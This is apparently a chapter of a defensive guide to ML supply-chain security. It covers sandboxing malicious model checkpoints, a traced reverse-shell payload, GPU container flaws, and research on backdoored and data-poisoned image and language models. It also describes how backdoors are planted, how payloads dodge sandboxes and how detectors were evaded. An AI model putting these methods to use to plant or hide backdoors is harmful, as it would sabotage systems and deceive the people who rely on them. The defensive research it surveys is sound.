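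Step 5 includes an inference because some payloads don't run until then. ModelShield's developers classified 19 of the 41 malicious models they found as acting in the execution phase, after loading. The true number is probably a little lower, since at least one of the 19 started its attack while the file was loading.

For a checkpoint that contains a whole model object, a short script is enough. Here `sample_photo` is the team's own function:

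```python
import os, sys, torch
from detector_tools import sample_photo

WATCHED = {"import", "pickle.find_class", "os.system",
           "subprocess.Popen", "socket.connect"}

def record(event, args):
    if event in WATCHED:
        print(event, args[:2], file=sys.stderr)

photo = sample_photo()
sys.addaudithook(record)
os.path.exists("/mark/load")         # leaves a marker in the trace
model = torch.load("detector.pt", weights_only=False)
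os.path.exists("/mark/inference")
model(photo)
os.path.exists("/mark/end")
```

The team runs it under `strace`, a standard Linux tool that logs system calls:

```
strace -f -e trace=%file,%process,%network -o trace.txt python watch.py
```

The `-f` option also traces any processes the script starts. The three marker lines let a reviewer separate loading from inference and ignore the thousands of calls that importing PyTorch makes.

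The function `record` is an audit hook. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) proposed these hooks to make the runtime's actions visible to security tools, and Python has had them since version 3.8. They can record the names of Python modules and functions, which system calls lack. For example, if a pickle file imports `os.system`, Python has usually loaded the `os` module already, so it opens no file and the system-call trace doesn't show the import. The `pickle.find_class` event still includes the module and function names.

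Audit hooks do not contain an attack. After a hacking contest used them as a sandbox, Python developer Victor Stinner (vstinner, 2021) pointed out that their design explicitly excludes this use. A malicious checkpoint runs in the same process as the hook and could, for instance, empty the `WATCHED` set. Earlier, on a mailing list, Stinner (2019) asked what would stop an attacker from deleting a local log. The team should run the script under an account that cannot write to the log files, and rely on the system-call trace if the two records disagree.

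### A worked log

On March 27, 2026, someone uploaded a model to Hugging Face that claimed to be a version of the language model Qwen2. Users downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the hub's scanners flagged it. The weights file was 10.2 kB, although a model of that kind needs about 300 MB. ModelShield's trace of the load, slightly simplified, looked like this:

| Event | Expected? | Explanation |
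|---|---|---|
| Python reads `pytorch_model.bin` | Yes | This is the file it was told to load |
| Python writes files to a temporary folder | Yes | PyTorch unpacks its older archive format there |
| Python reads `/etc/passwd` | Yes | A system library looks up user names during unpacking |
| Python reads the last 110 bytes of the pickle data and creates a process | No | Loading weights does not require another program |
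| The new process starts `bash` | No | The model has opened a command shell |
| `bash` connects to an outside address on port 11014 | No | The shell takes its commands from whoever is at that address |

Reading `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts, looks like theft when viewed on its own. The comparison run in step 6 prevents this false alarm if the trusted model uses the same archive format.

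### From ModelTracer to its successors

ModelTracer was an early tool of this kind. It records Python functions and system calls while a model loads, then looks for a short list of suspicious ones, such as `connect`, `execve` (which starts a program) and `chmod` (which changes a file's permissions). Its developers scanned 12,793 models and found 14 malicious ones. ModelShield's developers report that 84% of the models ModelTracer flagged were false alarms. If that figure comes from the same scan, ModelTracer wrongly flagged about 74 models, or 0.6% of the harmless ones.

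Three systems from 2026 judge a run differently:

| System | How it judges a run | Large scan | Malicious models found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | Looks for a few suspicious calls | 12,793 models | 14 |
| DynaHug | Compares the number of each call with harmless models for the same task | None | – |
| RE-MOAT | Flags any action outside a list of expected ones | 77,974 files | 23 |
| ModelShield | Looks for 195 sequences typical of attacks | 145,000 models | 41 |

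*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) presents RE-MOAT. Its short list of allowed actions for loading a PyTorch model covers reading the Python installation and the model's folder, writing to PyTorch's temporary folder, printing messages, checking the time and changing the process's own state. Keras may also start `uname`, a program that reports the system's name, so a rule against all new processes would cause false alarms for Keras. The researchers built the lists from about 1,600 harmless models. Checking whether one new action is legitimate took between 10 minutes and 3 hours, and they estimate that adding a framework takes one to two working days.

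All 23 files that RE-MOAT flagged were malicious, but nobody knows how many malicious files it missed. The scan covered only file loading, and it left out 10,815 files that needed packages the researchers had not installed.

In *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026) trained DynaHug on 2,000 popular models for each task. For text generation, it wrongly flagged 1 of 2,025 harmless models and missed 14 of 2,025 malicious ones. ModelTracer missed 265 of the same malicious models. But when ModelShield's developers ran DynaHug's text-generation version on the files used to test PickleBall, it flagged all 336, including 252 harmless ones. A known-good run is useful only if it closely resembles the run under test, so the example team should compare its checkpoint with another object detector.

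ModelShield links each system call to the model operation that caused it, even across threads and child processes. It flags most sensitive reads only if a harmful step follows. To detect data theft, it checks whether the number of bytes sent roughly matches the number read. Two of its 41 finds were real malware, and most of the others appear to be demonstrations by security researchers, judging by names such as `picklescan-bypass-poc`.

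On PickleBall's files, ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84 files labeled malicious:

| Reason for the miss | Files |
|---|---|
| Ran without doing anything harmful, for example only printing a message | 23 |
| Needed a package that was not installed | 5 |
| Attacked only Windows | 4 |
| Failed because of a mistake or a missing file | 4 |
| Contained no payload | 1 |

Installing the missing packages exposed the five files that needed them. RE-MOAT also missed 21 files that the original labels count as malicious, mostly ones that only print text. Its developers report no misses under their own definition of malicious, which excludes such files. A static scanner can flag these print-only files, which is one reason to use both static scanning and sandboxing.

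ModelShield's developers ran 10,000 Hugging Face models through both ModelShield and static scanners, which gives a better indication of what ModelShield misses in practice. The scanners flagged 565 models, of which 8 were malicious. ModelShield caught 5 of these. Of the 3 it missed, 2 crashed the loader before their payload ran, and 1 read a sensitive file but did nothing with it. A sandbox run that detects nothing malicious is therefore not a good reason to dismiss a scanner's warning.

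### Time and computing cost

ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model and an average of 17.8, not counting downloads, on a virtual machine with four processor cores and 16 GB of memory. At that average, the 510 checkpoints in the earlier example would take about two and a half hours. RE-MOAT added between 0.1 and 2.3 seconds of setup and up to about 3 seconds of tracing on a laptop without using a GPU. People spend more time preparing package environments and explaining unfamiliar events than the tools spend running.

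### Behavior that hides from the recording

The team can create some of the conditions that a dormant payload might be waiting for, but not all of them.

| The payload waits for | Partial remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A date or a delay | Move the clock forward and leave the process running | One more run for each date, with no way to try them all |
| A certain input | Run a varied set of real photographs | More computing time, and most possible inputs remain untested |
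| A GPU | Repeat the run on the type of card used in production | GPU time, and the model gains access to the GPU driver |
| A certain machine | Copy production's host name, accounts, folders and packages, with fake credentials | Constant upkeep, and an attacker may find another difference |
| Another operating system | Repeat the run there | A second machine and a second list of expected events |

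ModelShield stops after 300 seconds, so it would not catch a payload that sleeps for ten minutes. Running the model on more photographs also does not help it find triggers the model itself has learned, because a detector that misses a pedestrian makes the same system calls as one that spots the pedestrian.

A model that checks for a sandbox can leave traces by doing so. Nambiar and colleagues built four evasive models: one with a delayed payload, one with a staged payload, one with an obfuscated payload and one with a payload that detects virtual machines. DynaHug flagged all four. ModelTracer missed the last because it looked for a virtual machine by reading files that are not on ModelTracer's list. The test was small, and ordinary libraries read some of the same hardware information. Digregorio and colleagues knew of no models in circulation that used such tricks, but they do not claim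 that RE-MOAT would withstand them.

Harmless activity can also hide an attack. Libraries may download files, compile GPU code or open a socket the first time they run. ModelTracer flagged one harmless model only because a package the model imported opened a socket. The team can download everything in advance and run a trusted model first, so that most of this activity happens before the recording, but it has to repeat these steps after package updates. Allowing all downloads or all compilers would take less work, but would also allow a payload that uses them.

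### Isolation for models that need a GPU

The sandbox must also withstand attacks from code in the checkpoint. GPUs make this harder because the model needs access to the graphics driver, a large and privileged program.

| Method | Separation from the host | With a GPU | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Separate files, processes and network, but the host's kernel | Uses the host's driver and extra setup tools | Little, but a kernel flaw can break the isolation |
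| System-call filter | The kernel refuses chosen calls | Has to permit the calls that reach the driver | Rules are coarse and can break libraries |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | An ordinary program handles most system calls in place of the host's kernel | Passes GPU requests on to the host's driver | Slower file access, and support for fewer GPUs and driver versions |
| Virtual machine | Its own kernel, on simulated hardware | Can have a whole card and its own driver | More memory, slower starts and a card that others cannot use meanwhile |

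A system-call filter works best alongside one of the other methods. Linux's built-in filter, seccomp, can block new network connections, but Digregorio and colleagues note that it cannot easily treat the same call differently for different files. This makes it hard to allow a process to read the checkpoint but not a key.

Containers usually reach the GPU through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which has had repeated serious flaws. According to AVID, a specially made container image could access the host's files under the default settings in versions up to 1.16.1 (CVE-2024-0132). The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025) describes CVE-2025-23266, a container setup flaw rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, which let an attacker run code with elevated permissions. Wiz, which discovered the flaw, lists versions up to 1.17.7 as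 affected. Wiz had earlier used similar flaws to reach customer data at the cloud services Replicate and DigitalOcean.

The most recent of these flaws, CVE-2026-24260, became public on July 1, 2026, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives it a severity of 8.5. An attacker can change something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it, and may then be able to run code and gain privileges. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 and NVIDIA's GPU Operator up to 26.3.1 as affected. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as the fixed version and gives no suitable workaround, so the team has to update.

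A team that builds its own container image is protected from attacks that need a malicious image, such as CVE-2024-0132, but not from flaws that code inside a running container can exploit. A disposable virtual machine is therefore the better choice for a checkpoint from an unknown source. The team can do the first run without a GPU, since a payload that steals keys rarely needs one, and attach a GPU only for a second run.

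### Inspection and production

An inspection sandbox runs for a few minutes to help the team decide whether to accept a model. Slow tracing is acceptable there, and the team wants the payload to run. Production isolation stays in place as long as the service runs, to limit the damage if the inspection missed something.

In the example service, the worker that runs the detector only needs to answer the web front end, so it should have no cloud credentials, read-only access to the model and no way to open outside connections. If a payload then activates six months later, it can still falsify detections or stop the worker, but it has no direct route for sending data out. These restrictions also help when a malicious photograph exploits the image decoder, an attack that inspecting the checkpoint would not reveal.

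The team can continue to record system calls in production, but not with `strace`, which interrupts the program at each recorded call. Digregorio and colleagues recommend a method with less overhead, such as eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel. ModelShield already uses eBPF. RE-MOAT's lists needed no changes across the framework versions its developers tested, but a later update could add a harmless action missing from them. During an inspection, a reviewer would have to take some time to check that action. In production, a monitor that ends the process at every unexpected event would stop the service. The team should therefore begin with alerts and block only actions that the worker never needs, such as starting a shell.

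## Testing for faults stored in weights and training data

A model can pass every check described so far and still contain a learned backdoor. In such a model, the safetensors file holds only valid numbers, the code comes from a library the team trusts, and the sandbox records nothing unusual. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction in the weights that makes the model produce the output the attacker wants when a chosen trigger appears in the input.

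### A backdoor in one number

Suppose a very simple classifier labels a cropped photograph "cone" if this score is above zero, and "pedestrian" otherwise:

score = 4 × orange − 3 × height + *w* × patch

The first two measurements range from 0 to 1. The third is 1 if the picture has a certain checkered patch in the corner and 0 otherwise. In a clean model *w* is 0, and in a backdoored one it is 6.

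| Photograph | Orange | Height | Patch | Honest score | Backdoored score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.0, cone | 2.0, cone |
| Pedestrian | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | −2.3, pedestrian | −2.3, pedestrian |
| Pedestrian with patch | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | −2.3, pedestrian | 3.7, cone |

The two files differ in one number, and both values are valid. If the clean model labels 9,500 of 10,000 test photographs correctly and the patch appears in three of them, the backdoor lowers accuracy from 95% to 94.97% at most. Chance alone changes accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points between test sets.

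Real networks spread the rule over many weights, but the effect is similar. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on correctly labeled handwritten digits, along with digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and were labeled 7. The network then classified 60.5% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7, although it had never seen those digits with the patch during training. Without the patch, it misclassified at most 0.3% of them as 7.

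### How little poisoned data is enough

An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the model file by adding harmful examples to the training data, which is called data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

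For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share, so adding clean data to the training set did not weaken the attack. The same pattern appeared when an existing model was fine-tuned. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor, one that switched the output from English to German.

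Producing gibberish is a simple behavior to teach a model, and the study did not cover image models, so its figure of 250 may not apply to the team's photographs. But the result is a reason to rely less on checks based on proportions. If an attacker spreads 250 mislabeled cones over 100 batches of 10,000 images, the running total described earlier stays below its limit, which after 100 batches is 3 × 14 × √100 = 420.

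Screening the content of each example can also fail. If a dishonest supplier learns which of its examples the team rejected and is allowed to send new versions, it could keep rewriting harmful examples until some pass, even if the screen catches most attempts. A team that screens outside data should therefore limit how often a supplier can resubmit rejected examples.

### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

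Clarke and colleagues also found that checking datasets one at a time can miss a fault that appears only when they are combined. They instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German words. Every request for a list included the name Michael. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for just as long on the 5,000 lists alone did not produce this behavior.

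The likely reason is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training can link German to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The researchers express this in a simple regression model:

*L* = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*))

*L* is the share of the behavior that appears when the trigger is present, *p* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the number of clean ones. The similarity *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples:

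- No clean data: *L* = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 3%
- 100,000 clean examples of the same task: *L* = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 76%
- 100,000 unrelated examples: *L* ≈ 3%

The digit classifier gave similar results. When trained without clean copies of the digits 0 to 4, it classified 9.8% of the patched test digits as 7. Adding 9,000 clean copies raised this to the 60.5% reported above, while adding 9,000 correct images of other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

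A trial model trained on one supplier's images can therefore look harmless when the final model is not, so the team has to test the model trained on the complete mixture. The researchers also suggest removing features that identify a data source, such as a watermark on every picture from one website, but they have not tested this. The experiments used small models and deliberately poisoned data, so they do not show how often the problem occurs by accident.

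### The theoretical limit on detection

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The backdoored model comes from a dishonest training procedure that also returns a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the model's answer by slightly changing the input.

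| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| What the detector can use | The model's answers | All the weights and the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Random Fourier features, and random networks with one hidden layer |
| What the attacker does | Builds in a mechanism based on digital signatures | Tampers only with the random numbers used in training |
| Assumption | Nobody can forge the signatures | Certain mathematical problems have no fast solution |

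In the black-box case, nobody without the key can find any input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so testing more photographs cannot help. This result does not rule out finding the mechanism by inspecting the model itself.

Neither result means that every backdoor is undetectable. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites later proofs that extend white-box undetectability to larger image networks, but notes that they all assume the attacker constructs the weights. An attacker who only plants pictures on a website cannot do that, although the publisher of a checkpoint can. Goldwasser and colleagues expect backdoors made by data poisoning not to meet their definition of undetectability.

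*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the rule that recognizes triggers enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, then the training procedure can learn that rule. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the rule by running the same procedure. However, the defender needs examples that contain the trigger, and a team that has just downloaded a detector normally has none.

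### Testing behavior on clean and altered photographs

The simplest test is to add patterns to photographs held out of training and compare the detector's boxes before and after. A pattern does not always have to match the trigger exactly to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that one piece of a five-piece trigger phrase activated the backdoor in a small language model about half the time, though other models were less sensitive.

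A model's strong reaction to a pattern does not prove sabotage. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which presents the results of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, reports that models often learn false shortcuts by themselves, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers may be able to exploit these too. The team should hold the model back whether or not it was sabotaged.

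Some backdoors also affect a model's output on clean photographs. An object detector first proposes many overlapping boxes and then discards the duplicates. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count the boxes in each class before the detector discards duplicates. In a model without a backdoor, the class proportions are close to those in the training data, while backdoor training shifts them.

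Suppose the training data contains 60% pedestrians, 30% cars and 10% cones, but the proposed boxes are 40% pedestrians, 30% cars and 30% cones. The method measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical proportions and about 0.69 for proportions with no overlap. Here the divergence is 0.036, and the team would need results from clean detectors to decide whether that is suspicious.

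This method correctly classified 96.99% of 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN models on average. The test covered only triggers that disrupt the whole scene, and not local ones such as a patch that hides one pedestrian. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the test models, so accuracy on new models may be lower. The method relies on the training data's class counts, which a dishonest publisher could falsify.

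### Reconstructing the trigger

Instead of guessing patterns, a detector can search for the trigger. The method of Bullwinkel and colleagues does this for language models in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and generates text under 510 settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples this way.
2. It collects fragments that recur in the output.
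3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger, such as unusually predictable answers.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behavior enough.

The method detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed reply and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%.

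All of these triggers were fixed phrases. A trigger can also be a topic or an attitude, in which case the first step may produce little useful output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a similar form of sampling on a model whose trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to it. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports that another approach recovered meaning-based triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

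For image models, trigger reconstruction usually means searching for a small change that pushes many pictures toward the same wrong label. This can be very slow, and Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, report that one older tool takes more than eight days for a classifier with 250 classes. Reese and colleagues still consider trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in their program, especially for larger models.

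### Inspecting weights and activations

DFBScanner, built by Yu and colleagues, is much faster because it reads only the last layer of an image classifier. Training a classifier to give every triggered picture the same label often leaves unusually large or oddly distributed weights for that label. DFBScanner combines several measures of these irregularities and takes about a millisecond per model. Its error rates are the best among the 2026 detectors tested on a large collection of models.

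| Detector | Models | Triggers | Backdoored models missed | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Over 5,000 backdoored image classifiers; 12 architectures, from small convolutional networks to vision transformers | 20 types, from visible patches to subtle changes across the image | 2.83% | 0.95% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Language models, 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Fixed phrases | 6 of 47 | 0 of 13 |
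| Khilar, ordinary backdoors | Two language models of about 360 million parameters | Fixed phrases | 0 of 14 | 0 of 6 |

If 10 of 10,000 image classifiers had backdoors, DFBScanner would flag about 95 clean models and nearly all of the 10 backdoored ones, so roughly one in 11 flagged models would have a backdoor. The example team cannot rely on these figures because its model is an object detector. Reese and colleagues found that detection methods developed for one kind of AI often fail on another, and that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large models.

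Khilar's method looks for backdoor triggers by comparing a fine-tuned language model with its base model. It searches for a word that the changed weights affect unusually strongly, using at least five clean fine-tuned models as a baseline. In all 14 ordinary cases, its top candidate was part of the trigger. But the method failed on all eight models that Khilar trained specifically to evade it, using two trigger designs. The backdoors in those models still worked every time, and accuracy on clean prompts did not change. The method also cannot detect a backdoor that was already in the base model.

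Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning to find a backdoor requires controls, because harmless fine-tuning also changes the model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) pairs each backdoored model with one trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that looked like detections also appeared in these controls. Every method in the study failed on at least one backdoor or evasion.

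Detectors can also examine activations, the intermediate values a network computes for each input. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that several methods scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger once the model had learned it well, where the score is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Methods based on activations did worse on a complex trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports almost perfect separation of triggered prompts from others in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. However, the internal features that revealed a trigger did not always control the response, so switching them off is not a dependable repair. These methods judge individual inputs, which makes them more useful for monitoring a running service than for approving a model whose trigger nobody knows.

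### Backdoors in the computation graph

A model's computation graph lists its operations and how data flows between them. An attacker can add a backdoor to the graph directly, without training the model or changing its learned weights. In an object detector, for example, an extra branch could check the input for a pattern and, if it is there, replace the predicted boxes with an empty list.

An attacker can add a branch to a model saved in a format that stores its structure, such as ONNX. *ShadowLogic* (2025) notes that ordinary Python tools can edit an ONNX graph, and that the documentation of ONNX Runtime, which runs these files, describes no built-in integrity check. A sandbox would probably record nothing, because the added branch only does arithmetic.

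Graph comparison can find such a branch because the branch, unlike a learned rule, consists of separate operations that the intended design lacks. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) lists extra switches, shortcuts from input to output, and unfamiliar operations as typical signs. It also explains that pruning, which removes rarely active parts of a network, is a poor remedy because the harmful logic is in the connections.

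The team builds the detector from trusted source code, exports it with the publisher's exporter version and settings, and compares its operations, connections and fixed constants with those in the publisher's graph. A different exporter version may merge or rename operations and cause false alarms. This comparison does not detect learned backdoors. If the team instead loads only the publisher's weights into a detector built from trusted code, as it does for checkpoints, it never runs the publisher's graph.

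Testers who have no trusted design to compare a model against can check its activations instead, but this is a weaker test. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports a detector that caught 92.4% of triggered examples in one task but also flagged 9.93% of clean ones. At that rate, a service with 10,000 clean requests a day would get 993 false alarms daily.

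Graph comparison can also detect malicious training code, which may add operations to the computational graph by computing an extra loss for the backdoor. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) proposes comparing the graph with a trusted copy at every training step, because an attack can succeed even if it is active in only some steps. The check fails if the code can change the model without changing the graph.

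### What provenance records add

A provenance record lists a model's base model, training data, code and settings, and the people or systems that produced it. It cannot show that the weights are free of faults. A dishonest publisher can also falsify the record, and a signature can establish who issued it but not whether it is true.

The provenance record is mainly useful after a warning from another source. The team already records the address and download time of every web image, and the provenance record links those images to the models trained on them. If a website's owner reports that attackers replaced its pictures in March, the team can withdraw the affected models even if no detector flagged them. Without the record, the team would have to suspect every model trained since March.

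The record also makes it possible to retrain without the suspect images. This matters because, according to Reese and colleagues, completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem. They recommend combining provenance checks with careful data sourcing, input filtering and monitoring in operation.

Verified training would provide stronger evidence than a written record. In the version Goldwasser and colleagues discuss, a provider proves that it ran the agreed training algorithm correctly. The proof must also cover the random numbers, because tampering with them is enough to plant the white-box backdoor. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The method suits a provider that only supplies computing power, not one that also designs the training.

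For models it trains itself, the team should record the complete mixture of data in each training run, including the clean data. The same suspicious images can have little effect in one mixture and create a backdoor in another, so a list of those images is not enough.

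## Putting the checks in order in a build pipeline

A small team does not have time to run every check on every file. The example team can spread the work over six gates, which are points that a code change or artifact must pass before it moves to the next step. Each gate has conditions that block the change or artifact, findings that only produce a warning, and a named person who handles failures.

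### The six gates

| Gate | What blocks | What only warns | Who owns a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | A password or key; a violation of a coding rule that a tool can always decide | Other analyzer alerts, AI review findings without a reproducing test | Author of the change |
| Dependency install | A package that is missing from the lock file or has the wrong hash; a release less than three days old, unless it fixes a vulnerability | A known vulnerability in code that the pipeline never reaches | Engineer who runs the build system |
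| Model import | No full commit identifier; a pickle file; unreviewed Python code; a configuration entry that names an unapproved function | No publisher signature | Engineer who asked for the model |
| Training | A dataset hash that differs from the registry; a notebook that fails when run from the top | An unusual share of one label, possible data leakage | Engineer who started the run |
| Release | A file that differs from the one tested; a missing second approval; a failed accuracy or trigger test | A high score from a backdoor detector | Release manager |
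| Production | A checkpoint with the wrong hash or signature; an attempt to start a shell or open an outside connection | Other unfamiliar system calls, a shift in the detector's output | Engineer on call |

Most of the blocking conditions need no judgment. If the commit gate also blocked commits for every low-severity Bandit alert, it would stop so many harmless changes that engineers would look for a way around it. In a small team, one person can own several gates, but nobody should approve an exception for a failure they own.

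Cheap checks should come first when they reduce the work left for expensive ones.

| Check | Cost | What it makes unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes | Under a second per package | Reviewing a package again at each install |
| Comparison with the registry's hash | Seconds per file | Scanning a file at each load, until the scanner gets new rules |
| Refusing pickle at import | Under a second per file | Scanning, restricted loading and conversion for most models |
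| Vendoring a library's loading code | A few hours per library | Reviewing the same code for every model that uses it |
| Converting a pickle file in a sandbox | About half an hour of a person's time | Pickle loading everywhere else |
| Behavior tests on the trained model | Hours per release | Nothing, because no other gate looks for learned faults |

### One month, with numbers

The savings depend on what the team imports. Suppose it brings in 40 outside models in a month, under these assumptions:

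- Twelve repositories offer only safetensors, 18 offer both formats and 10 offer only pickle. Without a rule, engineers load the pickle copy from the 18.
- Each pickle file takes half an hour to run in the sandbox and convert. Scanners flag half of them, because many are YOLO detectors, and each flag takes another 15 minutes.
- With the rule, the team replaces six of the 10 pickle-only models, at an hour each, and grants an exception for the other four.
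- Six models need custom loading code, which comes from two libraries. A review takes three hours.

| Work | Hours without the two rules | Hours with them |
|---|---|---|
| Commit: 60 alerts at 5 minutes | 5 | 5 |
| Dependency install: 12 updates at 15 minutes | 3 | 3 |
| Import: 40 configuration reviews at 15 minutes | 10 | 10 |
| Import: pickle files | 17.5 | 8.5 |
| Import: loading code | 18 | 6 |
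| Training: 2 false alarms at 30 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| Release: 4 releases at 2 hours | 8 | 8 |
| Production: 10 alerts at 30 minutes | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 67.5 | 46.5 |

Refusing pickle cuts the number of files to scan from 28 to 4 and the number of flags from 14 to 2. It saves only nine hours, because finding six replacement models takes six hours. Converting all 10 pickle-only models would take 6.25 hours, compared with 8.5 for replacing six and converting four, so using replacements adds 2.25 hours but means the team runs less unknown code.

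Vendoring saves 12 hours here because the six models share two libraries. If each model came from a different library, vendoring would save nothing in the first month.

### Pinning and signing

These gates work only if the team later uses the same file it checked. A commit identifier or hash ensures this, but a version number or tag doesn't, because someone can attach the same name to different content. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how attackers rewrote the version tags of Trivy, an open-source security scanner, in March 2026. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without pinning a version and so ran the attackers' code.

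For Python packages, PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends a lock file with hashes, which `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes` can produce. The common `pip freeze` command is not enough because it records only names and versions. Someone with a stolen account could add a malicious file to an old release, and a version pin would not block it. PyPI has since reduced this risk by rejecting new files for releases older than 14 days (Willison, 2026).

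The registry's hashes don't protect against someone who can edit them, but a digital signature does, because forging one also requires the signer's key or account.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for signing models, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the procedure, in which a program hashes every file in the model's folder, lists each path and hash in a manifest, and signs the manifest. If someone later swaps "pedestrian" and "traffic cone" in the detector's list of object names, the hash of that file changes and verification fails, even though the weights are the same.

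Whoever verifies a signature must also specify whose signature they expect. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions for its Granite models give this identity as `granite.preview@ibm.com`. The team should get the identity from the publisher's official documentation, not from the repository it is checking, where an impostor can supply both the model and the identity.

A valid signature proves who signed the files and that they have not changed since. It does not prove that they are safe:

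| What happened to the detector | Result of verification |
|---|---|
| A hub employee altered the weights after publication | Fails |
| A stranger copied the model, added a backdoor and signed it | Fails if the team expects the original publisher, passes if it accepts any valid signature |
| The publisher trained on poisoned images without knowing it | Passes |
| An attacker took over the publisher's release system | Passes |

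Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying it before every use. It states that the guarantee holds only if the training system is uncompromised. The example team can do this for its detector by having the training system sign each checkpoint and the server verify it before loading.

Some large publishers already sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. IBM calls its own signing experimental and warns of breaking changes. OpenSSF describes a prototype at Kaggle that signs models automatically during upload, which protects files after that point but not between training and upload. Rejecting unsigned models would probably exclude most of the models the team wants, so a missing signature only triggers a warning at import.

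### Build levels and bills of materials

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a specification for recording how someone built a piece of software. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

| Level | Requirement | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes and missing documentation |
| L2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
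| L3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

If an engineer builds the team's container image on a laptop and writes down the steps, the image can reach L1 at most. Moving the build to a hosted service that signs its own records brings it to L2. The levels apply only to the build process, so an L3 build of malicious source code is still L3. Version 1.2 of the specification adds a separate Source Track, which covers how a project controls changes to its code.

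A bill of materials lists what a product contains. For the detector, it would include the base checkpoint's commit and hash, the dataset version, the training code's commit, every package version and the container's base image. Two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for models and datasets. When a package turns out to be malicious, the team can search its lists for the bad version and find every affected image within minutes. The list's accuracy depends on how it is produced, so the build system should generate it from the installed files.

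### Attacks that no model check would have stopped

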